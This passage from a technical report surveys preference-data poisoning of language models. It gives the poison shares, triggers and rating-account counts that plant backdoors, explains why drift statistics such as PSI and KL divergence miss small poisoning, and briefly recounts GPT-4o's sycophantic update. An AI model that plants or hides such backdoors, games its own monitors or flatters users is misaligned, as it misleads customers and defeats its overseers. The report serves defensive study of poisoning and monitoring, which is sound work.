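With 0.5% of the pairs (212) poisoned, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher more than half the time when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary requests did not fall even with 10% poisoned, so a standard accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning. A reward model with 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

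Passing the backdoor on to the language model was much harder. Rando and Tramèr trained versions of Meta's Llama-2 with PPO against the poisoned reward models. They then used a clean reward model to score how harmful the answers to 224 test requests were, with and without the trigger. In both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, the backdoor appeared only once about 5% of the pairs were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. These scores don't measure the percentage of requests on which the attack would succeed. Answers to requests without the trigger remained as harmless as before.

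A second round of PPO on the same data lowered the requirement to 3%, though the resulting backdoor was weaker than at 5%. Poisoning only conversations about murder also lowered it to 3%, but that backdoor worked well only on that topic and rarely on others.

Rando and Tramèr doubt that an attacker could supply 5% of the data in practice. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the developer reused the attacker's requests during PPO. A developer who used fresh requests would remove the trigger from that stage.

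In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data to make models produce propaganda rather than harmful answers. They added poisoned pairs equal to 1–5% of the original data, and the models trained with RLHF learned to mention a chosen person or product in a favourable or unfavourable way.

### Poisoned pairs in DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, ran a similar backdoor attack on the same Anthropic data, but trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO. Their main result is that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for the attack to work, but only if the attacker could choose exactly which pairs to poison.

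The attack selects pairs using a model trained on the clean data. It swaps the labels on the pairs where this model favours the chosen answer by the widest margin, since false labels there should do the most damage. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. For Llama-2, poisoning 0.5% of the data using selected pairs gave an average of 3.42, about the same as poisoning 4% at random (3.43). Poisoning 0.5% at random gave an average of 2.26.

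Selecting pairs therefore cut the required poison to about an eighth, but it requires access to the clean data and a copy of the model. The best pairs also differed between models. Among the top 0.5%, Mistral and Gemma shared 22%, while Llama-2 shared almost none with either. A rater who cannot choose which pairs to label would be closer to the random case, where DPO needed 4–5% poison, much like PPO.

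Attacks without a trigger were far less efficient. Poisoning a carefully selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as poisoning a random 50%. This roughly fits the calculation above, in which false labels have to outnumber honest ones when nothing distinguishes them.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly with DPO. One attack poisoned 3% of the Anthropic pairs so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The poisoned models mentioned the target more often than clean ones did, with an average increase over the four targets ranging from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not consistently safer. Without the trigger, most models stayed within 2 points of the clean version, although Llama-2-13B differed by 7 on average.

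A second attack poisoned 5% of another data set, and the trigger made answers worse. Helpfulness and instruction-following declined much more than truthfulness and honesty.

The effect depended heavily on the trigger. Mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B rose by 6 points when the trigger was the ordinary question "What do you think?" and by 97 points when it was the out-of-place word "SUDO". An attacker may therefore have to choose between a trigger that works well and one that looks natural.

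A trigger can also be ordinary information, such as the current year. Fu and colleagues added a current year to every request, then poisoned the pairs marked 2024 and 2025 and left those marked 2022 and 2023 clean. The trained models also gave unhelpful answers for 2026 and 2027, although neither year had appeared in training. If a developer routinely gives the model the date, such a backdoor would activate without any further action by the attacker.

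They also found that the logarithm of the number of mentions rose linearly with the poisoned share. On this fitted line, most of the growth comes at the higher shares. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B, going from no poison to 0.1% would raise the number of mentions by less than half, from a very low starting point. The line therefore does not support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour substantially.

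The more recent *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to make the models criticize AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned to rate the critical answers as more probable than the alternatives, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new requests. One likely reason is that DPO compares only the two answers in a pair, so an answer can become a thousand times more probable than its rival and still be too improbable for the model to write.

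### Why the two methods need different amounts of poison

DPO is built on the exact solution of the PPO objective, so with a perfect reward model and perfect training the two methods would produce the same policy. The difference comes from how each method optimizes toward that solution.

PPO can only reward answers that the language model writes. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one triggered request in a thousand. If the training data contains 212 triggered requests and the model answers each once, it will probably write no harmful answers, so even a thoroughly corrupted reward model would have none to reward. In DPO, the harmful answer is already in the preference pair, and training raises its probability relative to the harmless one whether or not the model would have written it.

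*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods with randomly selected pairs. The team used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and checked by hand whether it complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, DPO produced a backdoor that worked every time. Poisoning the reward model had no meaningful effect on the final model, even at 5%.

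They then also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning that comes before preference training, which gave the model some practice in writing harmful answers after the trigger. When only fine-tuning was poisoned, clean DPO or PPO afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. But when both stages were poisoned, the backdoor came back. With DPO, poisoning 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples in fine-tuning, about 22 examples, reduced the share of preference pairs the attacker had to poison from 2% to 1% or less. With PPO, the attack worked only when both stages were poisoned, as one would expect if poisoning the preference data alone fails because the model never writes the harmful answer.

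Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion": a developer who tests each stage separately could conclude that both are safe.

The result from Sanderson and colleagues also casts some doubt on the 5% figure for PPO. Rando and Tramèr also put their poisoned conversations into the fine-tuning data, for simplicity, and reported that the attack works without this step. Sanderson and colleagues found that it does not, but they used a different and much smaller model, so the disagreement is unresolved. An attacker who can reach only the preference data may need to poison more than 5% of it.

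The theory in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that DPO could be more robust than RLHF when the attacker's target is far from the model's starting point. The paper calculates how many preference pairs an attacker would have to add to turn a model into a chosen target, and finds that DPO tends to stay closer to its starting point when the target is distant. However, the analysis assumes simple mathematical models and an RLHF learner that always finds the best solution for its reward. It therefore leaves out a difficulty that PPO faces in practice, where the model must happen to generate the harmful answer before training can reinforce it.

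An attacker who swaps the label on an existing pair shifts the balance twice as far as one who adds a false pair, because the swap also removes an honest judgement. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a result by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds pairs may need many of them, while *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) reports that swapping labels on a small, well-chosen subset can be enough. Most of the experiments above swapped labels, but an ordinary user can only add new ratings, so the percentages from those experiments may understate what a user would need.

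### Votes from ordinary users

The attackers described so far could write triggers into training requests, and some could choose among all the pairs in the data set. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) has only a customer's text box and two rating buttons.

Such an attacker has to get the model to write the false answer before rating it. Hillel and colleagues did this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then giving a thumbs-up only when it chose the false one. GPT-5 complied, producing the false statement 43% of the time. An even split suits the attacker because the false answer appears often enough to be rewarded and training can still make it much more frequent.

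Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model, and a training method called KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single responses. The training data combined 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones. The false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also contained the question. Its scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

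Ordinary ratings did little to dilute the attack. In a test with false financial news, adding 100 poisoned ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings, much as Souly and colleagues found for poisoned documents, and probably for the same reason.

It is easier to make a model choose a false statement from a list than give it in answer to an open question, though. When the team asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, models trained on up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40% poisoned, went back to their old answers. It took 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000 to get false answers 16% of the time. Computer code was the exception, with 60% of the model's solutions switching off a security check on web connections after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel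 and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it state something new.

They also repeated the animal experiment with DPO. The effect was much weaker, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions, although they describe it as comparable. The evidence that a few hundred votes can change what a model writes is therefore strongest for habits like insecure code, and weak for facts.

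LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by the votes of visitors who compare answers from two models. In simulations based on 1.7 million real votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving up four places took 381 votes for the lowest-ranked model in that study but 3,127 for the one in fifth place, because models near the top usually have more votes.

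These votes rank models and do not train them, but they show the limits of the rule that only the count matters. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that the number of manipulated votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Every honest vote on a model's quality counts against the attacker, while an honest rating of a recipe in training data does nothing to correct a false claim about the stock market.

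### Accounts and ratings at the support company

The following arithmetic is illustrative. It uses the customer-support company's 50,000 fine-tuning answers a month and assumes that each of the attacker's accounts can leave 30 ratings a month, about one a day, without attracting attention. The table converts the shares from the experiments into numbers of ratings and accounts.

| Attack in the experiments | Poisoned share | Ratings per month | Accounts |
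|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor through DPO, selected pairs | 0.5% | 250 | 9 |
| Backdoor through DPO, random pairs | 2–5% | 1,000–2,500 | 34–84 |
| Backdoor through a reward model and PPO | 5% | 2,500 | 84 |
| General harm through DPO without a trigger, selected pairs | 25% | 12,500 | 417 |

These numbers apply only loosely to the company, which collects single ratings instead of pairs and uses ordinary fine-tuning on the approved answers. The attacker also has to send more requests than the number of ratings needed, because the assistant will not give the desired answer every time. Still, anyone who can open 9 accounts can probably open 84, so a 5% requirement is less reassuring for a public product than for a team of hired raters.

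An attacker needs far fewer ratings to target a narrow topic. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 approved answers concern one warranty, and the attacker wants the assistant to tell customers that they have no claim. A majority of those 500 is 251 answers, which takes 9 accounts and makes up 0.5% of the fine-tuning set. The other 49,500 answers are about routers, refunds and passwords, and teach the assistant little about the warranty. A majority of all 50,000 answers would take 25,001 ratings and 834 accounts.

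Wrong answers can do some damage without being a majority. Two accounts would be enough to make 50 of the 500 answers wrong, and a model that reproduces that mix exactly would mislead one in ten customers who ask about the warranty.

A narrow topic should help most when there is no trigger and the attacker has to outnumber honest raters. In Rando and Tramèr's murder experiment, restricting the poison to one topic only reduced the required share from 5% to 3%, but their attack had a trigger, which already separated the attacker's requests from everyone else's.

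### Manipulated ratings in practice

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports that a message is spam or "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of their own spam emails as not spam, hoping to shift the filter's boundary in their favour. Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but he does not mention whether any of them succeeded.

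Attackers also use ratings against other people's content. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in the Apple and Google app stores to push down its ranking. Those ratings may not have trained any model, but Bursztein concludes that people will abuse any feedback system once they realize it has consequences. Both cases predate today's chatbots and involved crowds or organized groups, whereas the warranty attack above would need only a handful of accounts.

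### When honest ratings change a model

Ratings can make a model worse even if everyone gives them in good faith. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

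OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to GPT‑4o's sycophancy, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its analysis an early assessment and did not claim that the ratings alone caused the problem.

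No attacker was involved, and OpenAI reported no false ratings. In terms of the pairwise loss, every label accurately recorded someone's preference, but people did not always prefer what was good for them. This changed the assistant's general manner, whereas a poisoner would more likely target one topic or trigger and leave other behavior unchanged.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well in automated tests, though none measured sycophancy, and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn a thumbs-up had a built-in advantage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results and released it.

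## What the population stability index and KL divergence measure

Drift statistics use counts of how often each kind of record occurs, so unlike user ratings, they don't require anyone to judge an answer. A team sorts its records into bins, such as topics or ranges of length, and compares each bin's share of the current data with its share of the reference window. KL divergence and the population stability index (PSI) combine these comparisons in slightly different ways.

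### Two formulas and a small example

Let e₁, …, e_B be the shares of the B bins in the reference window, and a₁, …, a_B their shares in the current data. For a record in bin i, the log-ratio ln(aᵢ / eᵢ) is positive if the bin has become more common and negative if it has become rarer. KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the current records:

KL(A‖E) = Σ aᵢ · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ).

It is never negative, because ln z is at most z − 1 for any positive z, and therefore

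−KL(A‖E) = Σ aᵢ · ln(eᵢ / aᵢ) ≤ Σ aᵢ · (eᵢ / aᵢ − 1) = Σ eᵢ − Σ aᵢ = 0.

Averaging over the reference records instead gives KL(E‖A), which is usually a different number, so a team that reports "the KL divergence" has to state which one it means.

PSI avoids the choice. Its definition is

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ),

and multiplying out the bracket, with −ln(aᵢ / eᵢ) = ln(eᵢ / aᵢ), shows that it is the sum of the two divergences:

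PSI = Σ aᵢ · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ) + Σ eᵢ · ln(eᵢ / aᵢ) = KL(A‖E) + KL(E‖A).

The table applies the formulas to the support company's router launch, with invented shares for five topics.

| Topic | Reference (e) | Current (a) | a · ln(a/e) | e · ln(e/a) | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 30% | 26% | −0.037 | 0.043 | 0.006 |
| Passwords | 28% | 24% | −0.037 | 0.043 | 0.006 |
| Deliveries | 25% | 22% | −0.028 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
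| Warranties | 15% | 13% | −0.019 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Routers | 2% | 15% | 0.302 | −0.040 | 0.262 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.181 | 0.099 | 0.281 |

KL(A‖E) is nearly twice KL(E‖A) here because routers make up 15% of the current records but only 2% of the reference. GARP, a professional association of risk managers, notes in *Probability of default pros and cons of the population stability index* that no bin's term in PSI can be negative, since the difference between the bin's two proportions and the logarithm of their ratio always have the same sign. A team can therefore see which bins produced a high PSI, and here routers account for 93% of it.

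When the changes are small, ln(aᵢ / eᵢ) is close to (aᵢ − eᵢ) / eᵢ, and PSI simplifies to

PSI ≈ Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ.

Each KL divergence is then about half of PSI. Because the change is squared, a change one tenth as large produces an index about one hundredth as large, so a small share of poisoned data tends to produce a very small index.

### A rule of thumb from credit scoring

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) credits Jeffreys with introducing the symmetric sum in 1948 and traces the name "population stability index" to Lewis's 1994 book *Introduction to Credit Scoring*. A credit scorecard gives a loan applicant points for attributes such as income, and the total indicates how likely the applicant is to default. Banks sort applicants by score into risk buckets, often ten of equal size.

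A bank that lends to 100 people, each with an estimated 5% risk of default over twelve months, must wait a year to check its scorecard by comparing the actual number of defaults with the expected five. Comparing this month's applicants with the people in the scorecard's original data gives an earlier warning, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*.

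PSI does not warn of every problem. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives the example of an economic downturn that makes the same kinds of applicants riskier. The share of applicants in each bucket stays the same, so PSI does too. This is called concept drift, and banks need other measures to detect it.

Lewis suggested that a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the scorecard. Banks widely adopted these cut-offs. Yurdakul (2018) mentions in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that a high PSI can lead to an internal investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

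Yurdakul also objected that people use the cut-offs without considering their error rates (how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change). He and Naranjo discussed this objection further in a 2020 journal article. Du Pisanie and colleagues also find such rules of thumb hard to justify statistically, and Potgieter and colleagues call the constants arbitrary.

Suppose ten bins each held 10% of the reference data, and now five have grown and five have shrunk by the same amount. PSI reaches the 0.1 cut-off when each bin's share has changed by about 3.1 percentage points, which means more than 15% of all records have changed bins. Reaching the 0.25 cut-off takes about 24%. A bank might reasonably decide that smaller changes do not justify the expense of a new scorecard, but that reasoning does not apply to an attack on a chatbot.

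### How large the index is by chance

Two samples from exactly the same population will differ a little, so PSI is almost never zero in practice. If nothing has changed, and the samples contain n and m records in B bins, then approximately

PSI ~ (1/n + 1/m) · χ²(B − 1).

Here χ²(B − 1) is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the squares of B − 1 independent standard normal variables. It appears because PSI is approximately a sum of squared sampling errors. There are B − 1 of them rather than B because the shares add up to 100%, which fixes the last share once the others are known. The average of such a variable is B − 1, so the average PSI is (1/n + 1/m) · (B − 1). For ten bins:

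| Records on each side | Average PSI with no change | Exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.000034 |

With 100 records on each side, the average PSI is well above Lewis's first cut-off. By this formula, PSI would exceed 0.1 in about 83% of comparisons and 0.25 in about 19%, even if the population had not changed. But PSI never reached either cut-off when Du Pisanie and Visagie simulated an unchanged population a million times at each of four larger sample sizes, from 1,000 to 1 million.

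Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from an unchanged population and from one whose true divergence from the reference was 0.1. They treated the reference shares as known exactly, which removes the 1/m from the formula and roughly halves the noise. The table gives the percentage of samples whose measured divergence reached 0.25 with ten bins.

| Current records | Population unchanged | True divergence of 0.1 |
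|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

The rule is less likely to flag the same change when there is more data. Potgieter and colleagues count this as a failure, which is a little unfair, because a larger sample estimates the true value of 0.1 more accurately, and 0.1 is below the cut-off of 0.25. The more basic problem is that nobody has shown that a divergence of 0.1 is harmless. In a large sample, the cut-off no longer separates change from chance and only reflects a judgement about which changes matter.

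An alternative is to take the cut-off from the chi-squared distribution, as in the last column of the first table. This controls false alarms from sampling, but makes the test too sensitive in large samples. In another of du Pisanie and Visagie's simulations, one of ten buckets fell from 10% to 9.5% of the population and its neighbour rose to 10.5%. With 100,000 records, the test at the 5% level rejected stability 99.99% of the time, although the PSI for this shift is only about 0.0005.

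For the support company's monthly log, the 5% significance cut-off would be 0.000034. Ordinary variation between months, from a public holiday or a late delivery van for example, would constantly exceed it. Neither the rule of thumb nor the significance test gives the company a useful cut-off, so it has to decide how large a change it cares about.

The formula also assumes that records are independent, but those in a log rarely are. For example, a customer who does not get an answer asks again in slightly different words. If every customer sent five nearly identical requests, the log would contain only a fifth as many independent observations as records. Even with no real change, PSI would then average five times the values in the table.

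Frequent checks increase the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that runs every day for 30 days has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm, if the days are independent. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), PSI raised false alarms on nearly all of 30 days for batches below 200 records, then stabilized abruptly as the batches grew. The chi-squared formula predicts an abrupt change like this for a fixed cut-off. With ten bins, the chance of a PSI above 0.25 falls from 19% when each of the two samples has 100 records to 0.3% when each has 200.

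The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 5% over 30 daily tests becomes 0.17% per test. In the same experiments, the correction greatly reduced false alarms from three other detectors, but those detectors also found fewer real changes.

### Proposed repairs

Potgieter and colleagues propose to stop testing whether anything has changed and test instead whether the change exceeds a tolerance. Their Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS) is the approximation to PSI from above,

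PRS = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ)² / eᵢ.

The user chooses δ, the largest acceptable change in any bin's true share, and a multiple M that marks a serious change. If the true share of bin i has moved by δᵢ, then n · PRS follows a non-central chi-squared distribution, which is shifted upwards by an amount that depends on

λ = n · Σ δᵢ² / eᵢ.

The method calculates λ for the worst case, in which as many bins as possible have moved by the full δ, and uses it to set two cut-offs. The bank keeps its scorecard below the lower cut-off, monitors more closely between the two, and rebuilds the scorecard above the upper one. With the settings in the paper's examples, a change within the tolerance leads to a rebuild at most 5% of the time, and a worst-case change of M · δ goes undetected 10% of the time.

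They tried PRS on anonymized data from a South African financial company. One portfolio had 50 borrowers in five buckets, which should have held 10 each but held 2, 9, 12, 13 and 14. PSI was 0.310, which means a rebuild under Lewis's rule, while the PRS result meant only closer monitoring. Another portfolio had 2,000 borrowers in ten buckets, which should have held 200 each but held between 160 and 250. PSI was 0.020, far below the first cut-off in Lewis's rule, but the PRS result meant a rebuild.

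PRS suits small samples better than large ones, at least with the recommended tolerance, because that tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. With ten equal bins, a million records and the multiple of 0.7 from the paper's examples, the tolerance δ is about 0.02 percentage points. A support company would then get the strongest warning for changes too small to matter, which is the problem PRS was meant to solve. A team with a large log would do better to set δ from the size of change it considers harmful, which the method allows within limits.

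Du Pisanie and Visagie propose measuring the largest relative change in any bin, max |aᵢ − eᵢ| / eᵢ, which keeps the tolerance fixed. With a 20% tolerance and six of ten bins included in the test, the cut-off falls from 43.0% for 1,000 records to 20.7% for a million, so it approaches the tolerance rather than zero as the sample grows. However, a small bin can easily exceed the cut-off, since a bin that grows from 0.1% to 0.2% of the data has changed by 100%.

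Du Pisanie and colleagues also suggest the overlap, Σ min(aᵢ, eᵢ), which is simple to explain to a manager because it doesn't use logarithms. In the router example it is 87%, so 13% of the requests have moved from one topic to another.

A different repair keeps the significance test but extends it to other measures. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model Monitoring*, derive benchmarks for KL divergence and for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If qᵢ = (aᵢ + eᵢ) / 2, then

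JS = ½ · KL(A‖Q) + ½ · KL(E‖Q).

Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. In the router example it is 0.030. When nothing has changed, KL divergence is about half of PSI and Jensen–Shannon divergence about an eighth, so the same cut-off is not equally strict for all three. A cut-off of 0.1 for PSI corresponds to 0.05 for KL and 0.0125 for Jensen–Shannon.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu tested the 5% benchmarks on simulated data. With 200 records on each side and no change, PSI raised false alarms 5.6% of the time, KL 6.1% and Jensen–Shannon 4.3%. When the average had shifted by a quarter of a standard deviation, PSI and KL detected it 32% of the time and Jensen–Shannon 27%. With 1,000 records on each side, all three detected it about 96% of the time, so the choice between them matters little for a large log. For smaller logs, Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least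 400 records on each side.

The paper's formula for the PSI critical value is safer to use than its printed value. For ten bins and 1,000 borrowers, the paper prints 0.0991, but the formula gives about 0.034 with 1,000 records in each of the two samples.

### Bins, empty bins and the reference window

The same records can produce a high PSI or a PSI of 0, depending on the bins. Du Pisanie and Visagie give an example with ten buckets that each hold 10% of the population at first. The shares then change to 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and so on, which gives a PSI of 0.275, high enough to warrant a new scorecard. Merging each pair of neighbouring buckets would give five buckets that each hold 20% both before and after, so the PSI would be 0.

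Finer bins hide less, but each contains fewer records, and the index rises by chance because its average grows with B − 1. Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise at least five expected records in every bin, preferably ten, and consider 10 to 20 bins typical in credit risk. When the data are skewed, they prefer bins with equal numbers of records to bins of equal width. Request lengths are usually skewed, so with equal-width bins, a few very long messages would leave nearly all the others in the first bin.

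PSI ignores the order of the bins. A shift from the shortest requests to slightly longer ones counts as much as a shift to the longest, if the bins involved have the same shares before and after. PSI therefore suits categories such as topics, which have no natural order, but it discards information when the order is meaningful.

PSI becomes infinite if a category occurs in only one of the two samples, because the ratio inside the logarithm is then zero or infinite. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues use leaves out bins that are empty in the current data, which can understate a change. Suppose five bins each held 20% of the data, and one falls to 1% while the others share the difference equally. PSI is then 0.61. If the bin empties completely and the formula drops it, PSI is only 0.045, although the change is larger.

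The usual alternative is smoothing, in which the team adds a small amount to every count or replaces a share of zero with a tiny positive number. The value chosen affects the result. For a new topic with 1% of the current requests and none in the reference window, replacing zero with 0.01% adds 0.046 to PSI. Replacing it with 0.0001% adds 0.092, which nearly reaches the first cut-off on its own. The team has to fix this constant in advance and use it every time. Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no such constant, because it compares each share with the average of the two, which is positive as long as either share is.

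The reference window determines which changes count as new. With a fixed window, such as the month after launch, slow changes accumulate until the index is permanently high. A rolling window, such as the previous month, avoids this but can miss a slow change. If the rise in router questions from 2% to 15% were spread evenly over twelve months, no month-to-month PSI would exceed 0.005, but comparing the last month with the original window would give 0.281.

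AWS recommends using training data as the baseline. This works for a scorecard, whose training data consists of earlier applicants, but training data is an awkward reference window for a language model because customers' requests to an assistant would look different from web text even on the first day.

The sizes of the two windows matter too. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that compares the centroid, or average position, of 500 reference samples with that of the latest 100. Its alarm threshold should be calibrated with samples of those same sizes, because the variance of the difference between centroids scales with 1/n + 1/m, where n and m are the sample sizes. This sum is 0.012 for the actual windows but only 0.008 if the reference samples are split into two halves of 250. When the threshold was set from the two halves, an agent that had not changed exceeded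 it about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

### Turning text into something countable

A credit score is already a number, but a request or an answer must be converted to one before it can be binned. Each conversion method keeps one property of the text and discards the rest.

Length is the simplest feature to compare. The team counts the tokens in each request or answer and divides the reference data into ten equal groups by length. This takes almost no compute and will show a change if customers begin to paste in whole documents. But it ignores meaning, so "you have a valid claim under this warranty" and "you have no valid claim under this warranty" fall into the same group or neighbouring ones.

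The refusal rate is the share of answers in which the assistant declines to help. A team can count refusals by searching for typical phrases or by using a second model to classify answers. Each answer goes into one of two bins, refused or not refused, regardless of what the customer asked for. The rate therefore stays the same if the assistant begins to refuse some harmless requests and comply with an equal number of harmful ones.

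PSI is also a poor way to summarize something as rare as refusals. If refusals rise by half, from 2% to 3% of answers, PSI is 0.004. Refusals would have to rise to about 8.6% for PSI to reach 0.1. A chart of the refusal rate would be more informative.

Topic clusters keep more of the texts' content. The team uses a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then groups the reference texts, and each new text is assigned to the nearest group. Each group's share of the reference texts and its share of the new texts can go directly into the PSI formula.

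Cluster counts don't capture differences between texts in the same cluster. All warranty questions may fall into one cluster, whether or not the customer has a claim, and merging topics into broader clusters can hide a shift just as merging credit buckets does. Texts on a new topic also go into an old cluster unless the team provides a bin for texts that are far from all of them. Reclustering the data each month would not help, because the bins would change.

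A team can also bin the embeddings directly, without clustering, but the number of bins becomes unmanageable. An embedding often contains hundreds of numbers. Dividing each into ten ranges gives a thousand bins for three numbers and a million for six, so even a log of a million records would leave most bins nearly empty.

One workaround is to compute a separate PSI for each number from its marginal distribution, which is its distribution taken alone. This ignores how the numbers are related, which can hide a change even with only two variables. Suppose half the requests concern routers and half phones, and half are about refunds and half about set-up. At first all four combinations are equally common. Later every router customer wants a refund and every phone customer wants help with set-up. Both marginal distributions are still 50–50, so both PSIs are zero, although two of the four combinations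 no longer occur.

Testing each number in an embedding separately also produces more false alarms. Embeddings commonly have 768 numbers, and at the 5% level, that many tests would produce about 38 false alarms in every comparison.

Comparing centroids, as in the agent monitor above, gives a single distance instead. This distance increases when the texts shift together in one direction, but if some texts move one way and an equal number move the opposite way, the centroid stays where it was. The centroid is also an average over all records, so a large change in a few of them moves it very little.

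Finally, any of these numbers can change because the measurement has changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. The same can happen to a log when the team updates its embedding model or the classifier that counts refusals. Unless the team reprocesses the reference window with the new version, PSI will combine the effect of the update with any change in the text between the two months.

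## Which kinds of poisoning change the inference log

PSI and KL divergence compare records in the inference log, which usually doesn't contain the poisoned training records. Poisoning can still change the log in two ways. The poisoned model may give different answers, which customers may rate differently. Or the attacker may submit false data that the log records, as with the false ratings at the support company.

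The table shows how five kinds of poisoning affect the company's log. In the first four, the attacker poisoned data from outside the log, such as a set of example answers that the company bought.

| Kind of poisoning | Requests | Answers | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused backdoor | No change | Almost no change | No change |
| Backdoor in use | Some contain the trigger | Those after the trigger change | Little or no change |
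| Targeted attack on one topic | No change | Those on the topic change | Perhaps more thumbs-down on the topic |
| Availability attack | More repeated questions | All kinds get worse | More thumbs-down |
| Flood of false ratings | The attacker's requests appear | Change after the next fine-tune | Change at once |

### A backdoor that nobody uses

A backdoor does nothing until a request contains its trigger, so an unused one should not change the log. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the answer agrees with the user. The trained model repeats users' mistakes after that phrase but still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, the same as before, so a tester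 would have to guess the phrase to find the backdoor.

Larger models behave the same way. Souly and colleagues report that *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), a study of backdoors that survive safety training, found that models with a backdoor performed as well as models without one. They also tested a poisoned version of Pythia on eight standard benchmarks, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's on each. Charts from Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, show that when the trigger was absent, the perplexity of the output from the study's models stayed low and flat while the backdoor formed.

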